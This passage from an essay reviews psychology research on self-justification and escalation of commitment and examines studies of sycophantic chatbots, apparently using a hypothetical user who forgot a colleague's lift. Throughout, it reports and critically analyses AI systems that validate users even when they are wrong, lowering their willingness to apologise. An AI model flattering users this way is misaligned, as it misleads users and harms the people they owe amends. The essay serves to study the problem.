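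Writing arguments for the policy made students more favourable to it than writing about other topics did (d = 0.26). Vaidis and colleagues think this may be dissonance as Festinger first described it, which inconsistency alone can produce, even without choice. In support of this, the students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, whether or not they could have refused.

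However, the students who felt most conflicted while arguing for the policy were less favourable to it afterwards, and the analysis didn't support the idea that discomfort led to the change of opinion. Self-persuasion is a simpler explanation, since people who spend five minutes thinking of good arguments for something find some of them convincing. The researchers point out that self-persuasion wouldn't require any discomfort, but this doesn't rule it out, because the students might have disliked the task and persuaded themselves anyway. The students who wrote about other topics also moved up by about half a point, perhaps because opinions that start near the bottom of a scale have little room to fall.

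If self-persuasion is the right explanation, Ruth could talk herself into blaming Omar just by spending the evening coming up with reasons he should have confirmed, even if nothing threatened her self-image.

Vaidis and colleagues tested only one method of studying dissonance. Their replication doesn't affect the findings of other dissonance research, such as studies of how people come to value things they have suffered for or how they react when someone points out their hypocrisy. The students also hadn't hurt anybody. But the experiment that many textbooks use to show that people justify their free choices is no longer good evidence that they do.

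### Staying with a failing choice

Suppose Ruth had insisted on remembering her promises without a calendar, against a colleague's advice. After Thursday, she could admit that her method doesn't work or resolve to concentrate harder. Researchers call the second response escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing course of action because you chose it.

Barry Staw published the classic experiment in 1976, with 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each student played a financial officer at a company whose profits were falling. Some students chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million. The others read that another officer had already made this choice. All the students then saw five years of results. Half learned that the division with the extra money had recovered while the other kept declining, and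 half learned the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

Students gave more money to the division chosen earlier if they had picked it themselves (d = 0.49) and if it had done badly (d = 0.55). The combination had an additional effect. Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it the most, about $13 million of the $20 million. Staw concluded that they were trying to prove they had been right.

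Two recent replications raise doubts about this. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, gave the same task to 400 American adults online. Participants gave the originally favoured division these average amounts, in millions of dollars.

| Who made the first choice | The division did well | The division did badly |
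|---|---|---|
| The participant | 11.49 | 8.41 |
| Another officer | 9.02 | 6.99 |

Participants still favoured their own choices (d = 0.41), but they gave more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly, which is the opposite of what Staw found. There was no sign that failure made people especially attached to their own choices. If anything, the extra amount they gave to their own choice was larger after success (about $2.5 million) than after failure (about $1.4 million), although this difference was not statistically reliable.

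People who had backed the wrong division therefore gave it, on average, less than half of the new money, though still more than a newcomer would have. Singer and Singer found a similar result in the 1980s when they repeated only this condition with 96 subjects, who gave the failing project 46% of the funds.

*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no preference for one's own earlier choice. Its 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, no matter who had picked it first. People who scored higher on tests of numerical skill and reflective thinking were no more or less likely to stick with a bad investment. Only 40 people split the money evenly, so laziness probably doesn't explain the result.

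Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish version because it might have affected the results by itself. Dhanda and colleagues, who followed Staw's procedure closely, did find that people favoured their own choices. The two samples differed in other ways, including language, so this may be a coincidence. But perhaps explaining why a choice was right entrenches people more than making the choice does. That would fit with the finding by Tetlock and colleagues that accountable people think less flexibly once they have taken a stand, and with the self-persuasion that may explain the tuition essays.

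Staw's design also has a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The students who chose a division had read the case and presumably thought that division was better, while those who inherited a choice may have preferred the other division all along. When the first group gave more money to the original choice, some of them may simply have still believed in it, which is reasonable after one disappointing result and needn't involve protecting their self-image. This would also explain why participants in Dhanda and colleagues' study favoured their own choices after good news, when they had nothing to justify.

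The same doubt applies outside the laboratory. In a 1988 study, David Schoorman found that supervisors gave more favourable appraisals to employees they had helped to hire. The supervisors may have been defending their decisions, but they may also have favoured candidates whose strengths they valued, and still valued those strengths when they wrote the appraisals.

Other tests have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues mention one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that failed to find it in marketing, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. The replication catalogue entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, from FORRT, lists another attempt, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, as mixed. Dhanda and colleagues also repeated a more everyday experiment, with 568 Americans. Participants imagined waiting at a bus stop with two friends who had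 a $10 bet on whether the bus would come soon. In the original 2007 study, people were keener to continue the bet if they had been responsible for starting it. The replication didn't find this effect.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues covered more than 160 studies of escalation and found strong evidence that people who have already spent money or time on something are more likely to continue. But a meta-analysis can't fully correct for unpublished experiments. The meta-analyses of induced compliance also found a medium to large effect, which disappeared when 39 laboratories tested it under a plan they had registered in advance.

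On current evidence, people probably favour their own past choices a little. A stronger claim is that they put extra money into a choice because it is failing and they are to blame. That claim has not held up well.

### Insecure managers and sceptical boards

In Frederick Fox and Barry Staw's 1979 experiment, as Tetlock and colleagues describe it, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. Accountable people also found it harder to write off money they had already spent and to admit their mistakes.

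Unlike the stranger in Tetlock's research, whose views were unknown, the board in this experiment was known to doubt the managers' policy. The managers had already committed themselves to that policy, so they had strong reason for defensive bolstering. If this carries over to Ruth, she will find it hardest to admit that she forgot the lift if she is on probation and her manager is already annoyed with her. A manager who wants the truth might do better to tell her first that her job is safe.

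Insecure managers may also have had a practical reason for sticking with the policy. Someone who will lose her job if the policy fails has little to lose by gambling on a recovery. This looks the same as self-justification from the outside, but reassuring her about her character wouldn't change her behavior.

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several techniques for getting people to give up on a losing course. Three seemed to help: setting a minimum target in advance and agreeing to change the policy if results fell below it, making failure less threatening to the person who had made the decision, and holding people accountable for how they made decisions. Holding people accountable for the outcomes tended to increase their commitment.

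The results on accountability have since failed to replicate. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They then ran a second experiment with more people and a stronger manipulation than the original, and again found no effect. This weakens the case for asking Ruth how she keeps track of her promises, at least as a way to get her to change her method.

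Their experiments were about accountability, so they aren't evidence against setting a target in advance. A target has the advantage of not depending on Ruth's mood or self-image. She could decide now that if she forgets one more promise this year, she will start using a calendar. She would then only have to notice that she had forgotten a promise, without deciding again whether she is an unreliable person.

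### When praise helps and when it backfires

If people defend their mistakes because admitting them threatens their self-image, making the admission less threatening should make them more willing to admit them. Claude Steele developed this idea into self-affirmation theory in the 1980s. He proposed that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and don't need to defend themselves against every specific criticism. Someone who has just been reminded that she is a devoted sister can therefore more easily admit that she was a careless colleague. In a typical experiment, participants choose a value that matters to them, such as family, religion or a sense of humour, and write for a few minutes about why it matters.

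Karina Schumann tested whether self-affirmation improves apologies in *An affirmed self and a better apology* (2014). A full apology is threatening because the person has to admit fault and perhaps promise to change. In two studies, participants recalled a conflict in which they had hurt somebody, then wrote what they would say to that person. Schumann had some of them affirm a value first. This group gave fuller apologies than the others and were less inclined to justify themselves or blame the person they had hurt.

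This is closer to Ruth's situation than almost anything else in the research on self-justification, because the participants had real victims in mind. But they only had to write down an apology for a researcher, which is easier than giving one to Omar, who might not accept it.

Affirmation can weaken or strengthen people's commitment to a failing decision, depending on what they affirm. In *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment*, Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues (2008) found that people became more willing to abandon such a decision after affirming something unrelated to it, but more committed to it after affirming the skills it had called for.

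The difference makes sense because only one of the affirmations bears on whether the investment was wise. An investor who has thought about being a devoted sister can give up the investment and still think well of herself. If she has instead just affirmed that she is a shrewd judge of companies, she has a reason to think that her choice was sound and that the bad results are temporary. Giving up the investment would also be harder, because it would contradict what she has just told herself.

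Ruth may find it easier to tell Omar that she forgot him and that it was her fault if she first spends a few minutes thinking about how much she cares for her sister. But if a chatbot tells her she is an exceptionally dependable colleague, she may decide that a dependable person wouldn't have forgotten without a good reason, and that the reason was Omar's failure to confirm.

Praising a person can therefore make them either more or less willing to admit a mistake. The riskiest praise is probably for the quality that the mistake has called into question, which is also the praise that comes most naturally to someone who wants to be comforting. For example, people are more likely to tell a friend who has shouted at her children that she is a wonderful mother than to praise an unrelated skill, such as chess.

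It is unclear how far to trust this distinction. Some of the early evidence for self-affirmation came from an induced-compliance experiment, in which Steele and Thomas Liu found in 1983 that affirming a value reduced the usual change of opinion. Vaidis and colleagues list it among the studies with only about 20 people in each group. If free choice doesn't produce that change of opinion, it is hard to know what the affirmation was reducing.

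Larger tests of self-affirmation in other areas have also been disappointing. Teachers in one American school district gave pupils short writing exercises about their values, and the first large trial found that the exercises helped minority pupils at risk of stereotyping. Hanselman and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercises with the next group of pupils in the same district and found no benefit. This doesn't refute Schumann, because school marks depend on far more than a willingness to admit fault, but it shows that a promising result with these exercises can fail to replicate even when the setting and procedure stay the same.

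The theory also has a problem. Steele and Liu thought that affirmation relieves the discomfort, so people no longer need to change their opinions. But discomfort is also one reason people apologise. If Ruth feels entirely at peace after thinking about her sister, she may not ring Omar at all. Schumann's participants couldn't avoid the matter like this, because the researcher had asked them to write something to the person they had hurt. An affirmation may work best when somebody then asks the person affirmed directly about what happened.

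## Whether an agreeable AI counts as someone to answer to

When Ruth asks a chatbot "Was I wrong?", she explains herself and gets a verdict, much as she would with her manager. If this made her feel that she had to answer for Thursday, it might make her more honest with herself. The research on accountability suggests an argument that it won't:

1. People examine their own conduct when they expect to answer to someone who will judge the account and whose verdict is still open.
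2. Users can foresee that an agreeable AI will take their side.
3. Users often consult it after they have acted.
4. Consulting it therefore leads them to defend what they did, or leaves their thinking as it was, but doesn't make them more self-critical.

### What the argument can show

The experiments on opinions and essays provide good support for the premise about open-minded judges, but it covers only one situation in which people examine their conduct. Ruth might look for her own faults because she feels guilty, and someone who types "Was I wrong?" has presumably started looking. The argument therefore shows at most that an agreeable chatbot adds nothing to the thinking she would have done anyway.

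It also gives little reason to expect defensiveness. People engage in defensive bolstering when they expect criticism, and an agreeable chatbot isn't going to criticise Ruth. She could still talk herself into blaming Omar as she types, just as she could when writing in a diary.

Even a strict chatbot might be a poor audience. Accountability needs consequences, and *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls conversations with AI "largely consequence-free". Having to defend their essay grades also had little effect on students who stayed anonymous, and Ruth is nearly anonymous because the chatbot won't tell anyone in her office. Still, according to earlier research discussed in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), some people hold back from chatbots because they feel judged, so real consequences may not be essential.

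If the chatbot isn't an audience at all, the argument conflicts with the 1989 finding that anonymous people thought no less flexibly after taking a stand. Talking to the chatbot shouldn't then make Ruth think less flexibly. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that people who received approving replies felt more in the right, and less willing to make amends, than people who received disapproving ones. Perhaps the approving replies changed nothing and the disapproving ones made people think again. The experiments can't rule this out because they didn't include a group that received no reply.

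It is harder to explain how accountability could have produced the difference. Accountability works through people expecting to have to explain themselves, so it should affect them before the audience responds. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a ready-made reply. They never had to explain themselves to the AI, but the replies still affected them. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own, but they were randomly assigned a chatbot, so both groups should have had the same expectations when they started typing. The difference between the groups must therefore have begun with the chatbots' replies.

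The accountability argument is therefore mainly about what Ruth thinks and writes before she gets an answer. To test it, researchers would have to tell people what kind of AI they were about to consult and then look at their first message.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dispute with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A second group saw the same warning plus a sentence about the harm this does, a third saw only a notice that the chatbot was an AI, and a fourth saw no message.

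The warnings made the chatbot's verdict easier to foresee, so if the accountability argument is right, they should have made people less self-critical, but they didn't. People who saw either warning felt very slightly less in the right than people who saw no banner (d = −0.08 and −0.09), which could be chance, and they were about equally willing to make amends. But the warnings could also have made people discount the chatbot's approval, which would make them more self-critical, and the two effects might have cancelled out.

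The paper's title claims a bit more than the results support. The warnings lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations. That drop was statistically reliable and the drop in how right people felt was not, but the two were nearly the same size. The warnings seem to have had little effect on either, so we can't learn much from the experiment about people who really expect a chatbot to take their side.

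### Whether users see the verdict coming

Ruth herself, not just researchers, has to expect a chatbot to side with her. But there is a good deal of evidence that people don't recognise agreeable chatbots as agreeable.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". On average, they rated approving and disapproving models as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political issues with chatbots. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. We'd expect this from people who think they are right, because they would expect a fair judge to agree with them.

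This is a serious objection to the accountability argument. If Ruth believes the chatbot is fair, she doesn't know what its verdict will be, much like someone who expects to face a stranger with unknown views. She will then probably look for the weak points in her story before she sends it. Mistaking an agreeable AI for a fair one might therefore do her some good, but only until it replies.

However, people gave these ratings after the chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them, so the ratings don't show what people expected. The questionnaire in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) includes a more relevant item, on whether the AI would have agreed "even if my actions were clearly in the wrong". This is nearly the same as asking whether the verdict was settled in advance. About 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts, each with an AI reply at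 one of five levels of approval, from critical to gushing. The stronger the approval, the more sycophantic they found the AI. Trust rose with mild approval but fell when the approval became extreme.

So people can recognise flattery when they read a series of replies to invented conflicts, but they do worse when they are busy with a problem of their own. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used two chatbots, one of them sycophantic, to solve problems, and half of the people noticed no difference. One said that if you're stuck in your own head, you follow the same path as the chatbot and don't notice. But when the researchers asked about chatbots in real life, 12 of the 24 described one that had contradicted itself to keep agreeing with them.

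People seem to recognize flattery more by its tone than by agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) varied whether a chatbot complimented users and whether it adapted its position to theirs, in an experiment with 224 people. Adapting made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and less trustworthy, but it made a neutral one seem more so. In an example from Stanford's article, a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model expressed approval in neutral-sounding language, calling this "unconventional" but attributing it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Someone watching for gushing praise could easily miss that approval.

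People also don't seem to notice, or mind, when an already agreeable chatbot becomes much more so. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a separate test on 1,591 quarrels told from both sides, the default version cleared both parties in 25% of cases and the most sycophantic version in 63%. Participants nevertheless rated these two versions about equally for respect, trust and satisfaction. They gave lower ratings to a version told to put accuracy first, although it was also told to stay respectful.

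Some users catch chatbots flattering them, usually by testing them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users proposed ideas they knew were bad, put the same question to several chatbots, or pretended to be someone else. Ruth could try the last of these by telling the story as Omar would. But people who post about flattery are presumably more alert to it than most.

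Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of Cheng and colleagues' paper, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't know how the flattery affects them. That fits most of these results. Ruth may well know that chatbots tend to agree with people and still think this one agrees with her because she is right.

### Before or after the act

Anyone who asks whether they were wrong has already acted, so the premise about timing holds in the cases that matter here. None of these studies measured what share of requests for advice are of this kind.

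But a person can act without taking a position. Ruth has begun to take one, because her message already mentions that Omar never confirmed. It's unclear whether saying this to a chatbot commits her to it.

One large experiment suggests that an agreeable AI might not count as someone to answer to. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults tasks such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, usually starting with a prepared message that included their leaning. Although 62% of the considerations the default chatbot raised favoured that leaning, people who talked to it ended up less attached to their initial leaning than people who decided alone.

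But the participants had nothing to be ashamed of and had not yet made their decision. Someone leaning towards keeping most of $3 can change her mind without admitting that she has hurt anyone.

### Other explanations for the effect of approval

If accountability doesn't explain why approving replies change how people see their conduct, there are at least four other possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

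The simplest explanation is that people take approval as evidence. Ruth asks because she isn't sure, and she gets an answer from a system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing and appears to have no stake in the matter. It's natural for her to become more confident, even if the reply contains nothing false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the selection of facts people see. In its experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers (the numbers had to be even). Those who used an ordinary chatbot did no better than those who used one instructed to confirm their guesses. People who saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

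Knowing about the bias doesn't fully protect people from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies. This user is less likely than an uninformed one to become convinced of something false, but it can still happen. In a quarrel, the chatbot also has only the facts the user supplied, so Ruth may treat its agreement as a second opinion when it is largely her own opinion reworded.

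Approving replies might instead draw attention away from the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies in their study were less likely than the disapproving ones to mention or consider the other person's point of view. A reply about how exhausted Ruth was on Thursday keeps her thinking about her own week, when she might otherwise have pictured Omar outside his flat. This could happen even if she didn't trust the chatbot or believe its verdict.

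*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 1,099 people. Those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so perhaps criticism makes people think about the other person and approval doesn't.

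A third possibility is moral licence. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, who found that people felt freer to express views that might look prejudiced after showing that they were unprejudiced. Similarly, if a chatbot tells Ruth that she is obviously a caring colleague, she may feel entitled to skip the apology. She could do this while still admitting that she was at fault, which the other explanations don't predict. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people rate themselves further above average on traits such as empathy, so chatbots can apparently give people the favourable self-image that moral licence requires. But Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind after three weeks of conversations.

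Finally, a chatbot's approval may relieve people enough that they stop seeking other opinions. Ruth feels uneasy, the chatbot makes her feel better, and she doesn't ask her manager or ring Omar. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had talked the matter through enough. This could do a lot of harm in ordinary life, even if the chatbot never changed Ruth's mind. It would also make her less accountable, by keeping her from people she would have had to answer to.

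The table shows what each explanation predicts. "Effect" here means that people feel more in the right or become less willing to make amends.

| Explanation | User thinks the AI is objective | Timing | User learns that the adviser is an AI | AI approves of the person but not the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | More self-criticism before the reply | Matters most before the user takes a position | Less self-criticism, if only people count as an audience | No effect, unless it gives away the verdict |
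| Approval as evidence | Larger effect | Similar before and after the act | Smaller effect, if the user trusts AI less than people | Little effect |
| Attention | No difference | Largest straight after the reply | No difference | Some effect, if the user keeps thinking about herself |
| Moral licence | Slightly larger effect, because the praise seems deserved | Largest just before the user decides whether to make amends | Smaller effect, if praise from a machine counts for less | Full effect |
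| Relief | Larger effect, because the matter seems settled | Largest while the user still feels uneasy | Little difference, if the reply is comforting anyway | Some effect, if it is comforting enough |

Cheng and colleagues found that approval had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which fits the explanations based on evidence and relief. But people may call an adviser objective because they found its reply convincing. Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from a person trusted the source more, but approval affected both groups about equally. The attention explanation predicts this result, which fits poorly with the idea that people defer to a source they trust.

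The evidence explanation still holds if people respond to the arguments in a reply more than to the authority behind it, since an argument is as good from a machine as from a person. This would also help explain why the warning banners did so little. Two studies of other subjects support this explanation. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third political experiment, in which some chatbots gave facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement or flattery did.

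On this evidence, a reply to Ruth would probably do the most harm by arguing well that Omar should have confirmed. Praise for her kindness would matter less, although it could matter more in a quarrel than in a discussion of gun control, because a quarrel puts her own character in question. An experiment on real quarrels, in which an AI praised some people's character and defended other people's actions, would help settle this.

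### Friction and candour

The psychologist Anat Perry makes a broader case against agreeable advisers in her commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), which *Science* published alongside Cheng and colleagues' paper. Talking to real people about our behaviour often produces friction. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She argues that distorted feedback gradually makes us worse at dealing with other people.

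Perry's case doesn't depend on whether a chatbot counts as an audience. Even if the chatbot has no effect on Ruth's thinking about Thursday, an evening with it could replace a conversation in which a friend winced at the two missed calls. The effect Perry describes would take years to show up, and the longest experiment here lasted three weeks. In it, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic AI spent as much time with others and were as intellectually humble as people who used a neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

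Pushback can also make people hold more firmly to their position, as the insecure managers facing a sceptical board did. People who expect a bad reaction may leave out the worst part of the story, which gives the friend little to react to.

One argument for a listener who doesn't judge is that Ruth might tell a chatbot about the calls precisely because nothing will happen to her if she does. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), nearly 1,900 participants reported more comfort and willingness to share with a chatbot than with a human partner (d = 0.36). A user of AI companions in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) said, "I can tell it anything. It's not going to judge." *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* cites an experiment by Pickard and colleagues in which people disclosed shame, probably the best match for Ruth's situation, more readily to a voice without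 a body than to a human interviewer.

The benefit isn't universal. The participants who chose to share with a human thought people were just as non-judgmental as AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they disclosed a lot. However, unhappy people may have more to disclose and fewer people to tell.

People can also be open about their feelings and still give an unfair account of a quarrel. In the invented case, Ruth left out the calls even when talking to a chatbot, perhaps because she was also hiding them from herself. Someone who tells the whole story may still judge it unfairly, since expecting to face the non-judgmental Chris made students no stricter with themselves.

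It might therefore be best to be candid with a chatbot first and then talk to someone who will judge. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 young American adults how AI should help with situations such as a conflict with a parent or partner. Several wanted a low-stakes place to rehearse a difficult conversation. One had already told a chatbot how such talks with a particular person usually went, then asked how to word things and how to withdraw if necessary. Ruth could practise telling Omar that she forgot him. But after a sympathetic rehearsal, she might feel she has dealt with it and not ring him.

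## Experiments on admitting fault and making amends

Suppose the chatbot has told Ruth that anyone would forget a lift in a week like hers. She still has to decide whether to ring Omar and what to say. Cheng and colleagues studied this decision in three experiments with 2,405 American adults, comparing AI replies that approved of what people had done in a quarrel with replies that disapproved. These experiments are the main evidence that agreeable chatbots make people slower to own their mistakes, but none of them included a neutral reply, which is an important limitation.

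### The three experiments

In Studies 2a and 2b, 1,605 people imagined that they had written one of four posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit readers had blamed the writer of each post and GPT-4o had cleared the writer, but participants knew neither verdict. In one post, a man whose wife is six weeks pregnant shares the news with his parents, and then his siblings, during Christmas at his brother's house. The brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news and spends the rest of Christmas in tears.

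Some participants read a reply telling the man that he had tried to be considerate and shouldn't feel guilty. Others read that sharing the news in her home was insensitive, and that he could have told his parents privately at a better time. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. One question asked how right or wrong their behaviour had been. Three more asked whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The researchers averaged these three answers into a score for willingness to repair.

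That score combines several parts of owning a mistake, so it can't show whether approval affected all of them or mainly one. It also measures what people think they should do, rather than what they do. Ruth may believe she should ring Omar and still put it off until he has found another job.

For Study 3, which used real conflicts, the researchers recruited 1,713 people and kept those who had been through something "very similar" to one of four situations, such as leaving someone out of a party or meddling in a friend's love life. They chose low-stakes situations in which either side might have a point. The final 800 participants each described their conflict to an AI and discussed it for eight turns.

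Both versions of the AI ran on GPT-4o. The researchers told one to regard the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to take the opposite view. In examples described by The Decoder, a technology news site, the approving AI backed a user's decision not to invite their sister and praised how they had communicated, while the disapproving AI called it unjustified to exclude a brother and pressed the user to consider his point of view. The researchers told both versions to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it. Unprompted suggestions to apologise therefore don't explain why people who talked to the disapproving AI became more willing to do so.

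### How much difference approval made

The table shows how far the approval group's average was above or below the disapproval group's, in points on the 1-to-7 scales and as a percentage.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a, imagined quarrel | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Study 2b, imagined quarrel | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
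| Study 3, own quarrel | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In Study 2a, the average rating for feeling in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 3.3 after disapproval and about 5.3 after approval. These averages differ by two points and fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, so on average one group thought they had been somewhat wrong and the other somewhat right. This is more informative than the percentage increase people usually quote, which depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. The increase here is 62%, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 would have given 89%.

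The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels. That makes sense, because someone who imagines being the man at Christmas knows only what they have read in one paragraph and one reply, whereas Ruth remembers making the promise. Even after eight turns with an AI that treated their behaviour as morally unacceptable, participants in Study 3 rated themselves close to the midpoint on average.

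In every experiment, approval affected how right people felt more than it affected their willingness to make amends. In Study 3, the differences were about 0.64 and 0.26 standard deviations respectively, estimated from the published confidence intervals. People also have reasons to apologise that are unrelated to fault. Ruth might apologise to Omar because they share an office, while privately thinking that he should have confirmed.

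In the imagined quarrels, people who got disapproval ended up closer to the Reddit verdict, which is some evidence that they judged themselves better. Study 3 is good evidence that an AI can influence how people judge their own conduct, but not that disapproval made their judgments fairer, because nobody established who was really at fault and the researchers decided at random whether the AI would approve. Some of the people the AI criticised had presumably done nothing wrong, and may have come away thinking they owed somebody an apology, so a higher repair score isn't always better.

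### What people wrote to the other person

Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. In them, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This looks like the paper's most realistic result, since writing an apology is closer to making one than ticking a box is.

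The letters almost certainly came from the imagined quarrels in Studies 2a and 2b, though the paper doesn't specify this. Participants in those studies wrote to the other person, whereas those in Study 3 wrote only about their impression of the AI. The apologies were therefore addressed to a fictional sister-in-law. Participants were also told to explain to her why they were in the right or in the wrong, and anyone who accepted the AI's verdict would naturally repeat it. The letters are thus largely a second measure of how right people felt. They don't measure how many people would apologise without being prompted.

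The letters may even have enlarged the other effects, because participants wrote them before rating themselves. Those who had just read that they were in the right then had to write down reasons for it, which may have convinced them further, just as the students who wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees became slightly more favourable to them. If Ruth's chatbot offers to draft a message explaining her side to Omar, editing it might make her more convinced of her side.

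Half of the people who received approval still apologised or admitted fault. Some probably apologised for the upset without accepting that they had caused it, and the 50% figure doesn't separate these apologies from admissions of fault.

### Tone, labels and trust

In Study 2a, the researchers also varied the tone. The warm version of the disapproving reply began "Hey there", sounded like a friend, and expressed confidence that the man would handle things better next time. The neutral version began by saying that he was in the wrong. Tone made no reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The estimates are imprecise enough that a friendly tone could still change the effect of approval by about half a point, which is small compared with the two-point gap.

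Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an AI's style is unlikely to solve the problem, but the same experiment suggests that a warm tone might let an AI tell Ruth that she let Omar down without losing her trust. When both replies were neutral in tone, people rated the approving AI 0.61 points higher on moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and goodwill. A warm tone cut that lead by 0.57 points. The result was only just statistically significant and needs repeating, but it fits Isley and colleagues' finding that people prefer critical comments that acknowledge their point of view.

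In Study 2b, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants gave the supposed human higher ratings on every measure of trust and quality, including 1.09 points more for moral trust. Yet approval swayed both groups about equally. Telling people that they are talking to a machine may therefore lower their opinion of it without making them any more likely to make amends.

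In Study 2b, approval also had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective (β = 0.72 for feeling in the right and −0.52 for willingness to repair). This result is harder to interpret because people rated the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply. To find out whether the belief in its objectivity came first, researchers would have to vary how objective the adviser seems before it gives any advice. In Study 2a, approval had a larger effect on feeling in the right among people with a favourable attitude to AI, but the researchers didn't find this reliably in Study 3, when people discussed their own lives.

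In the live chat, people trusted the approving AI more than the disapproving one and were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues see this as a perverse incentive, because the behaviour that does harm also brings users back. They are probably right, but this comparison exaggerates the incentive. The disapproving AI found fault with everybody, including people who had behaved well, so people had good reason to distrust it. To show that flattery attracts users, an experiment would also have to offer them a more sensible AI.

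### The missing neutral reply

The same weakness affects the results on fault and amends. Let A, N and D stand for how right people feel after an approving, a neutral and a disapproving conversation. Cheng and colleagues measured A − D, which is the sum of two effects:

A − D = (A − N) + (N − D).

A − N is how much approval raises the score compared with a neutral conversation, and N − D is how much criticism lowers it. In Study 3, scores averaged just over 5 after approval and just over 4 after disapproval, so the two effects add up to 1.04 points. If people would have averaged just over 4 after a neutral conversation, approval accounts for the whole difference. If they would have averaged just over 5, approval had no effect and criticism made people reconsider. The results are consistent with both possibilities and with anything in between.

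Cheng and colleagues write that a single interaction with sycophantic AI "reduced" people's willingness to take responsibility, but they showed only that willingness was lower after approval than after criticism. Because they didn't ask people how right they felt until the end, we can't tell which group changed.

If approval does the harm, developers could remove the praise and leave the rest of the reply alone. If people change their minds only in response to criticism, removing the praise would not change Ruth's mind, and developers would have to get the AI to tell her when she is wrong.

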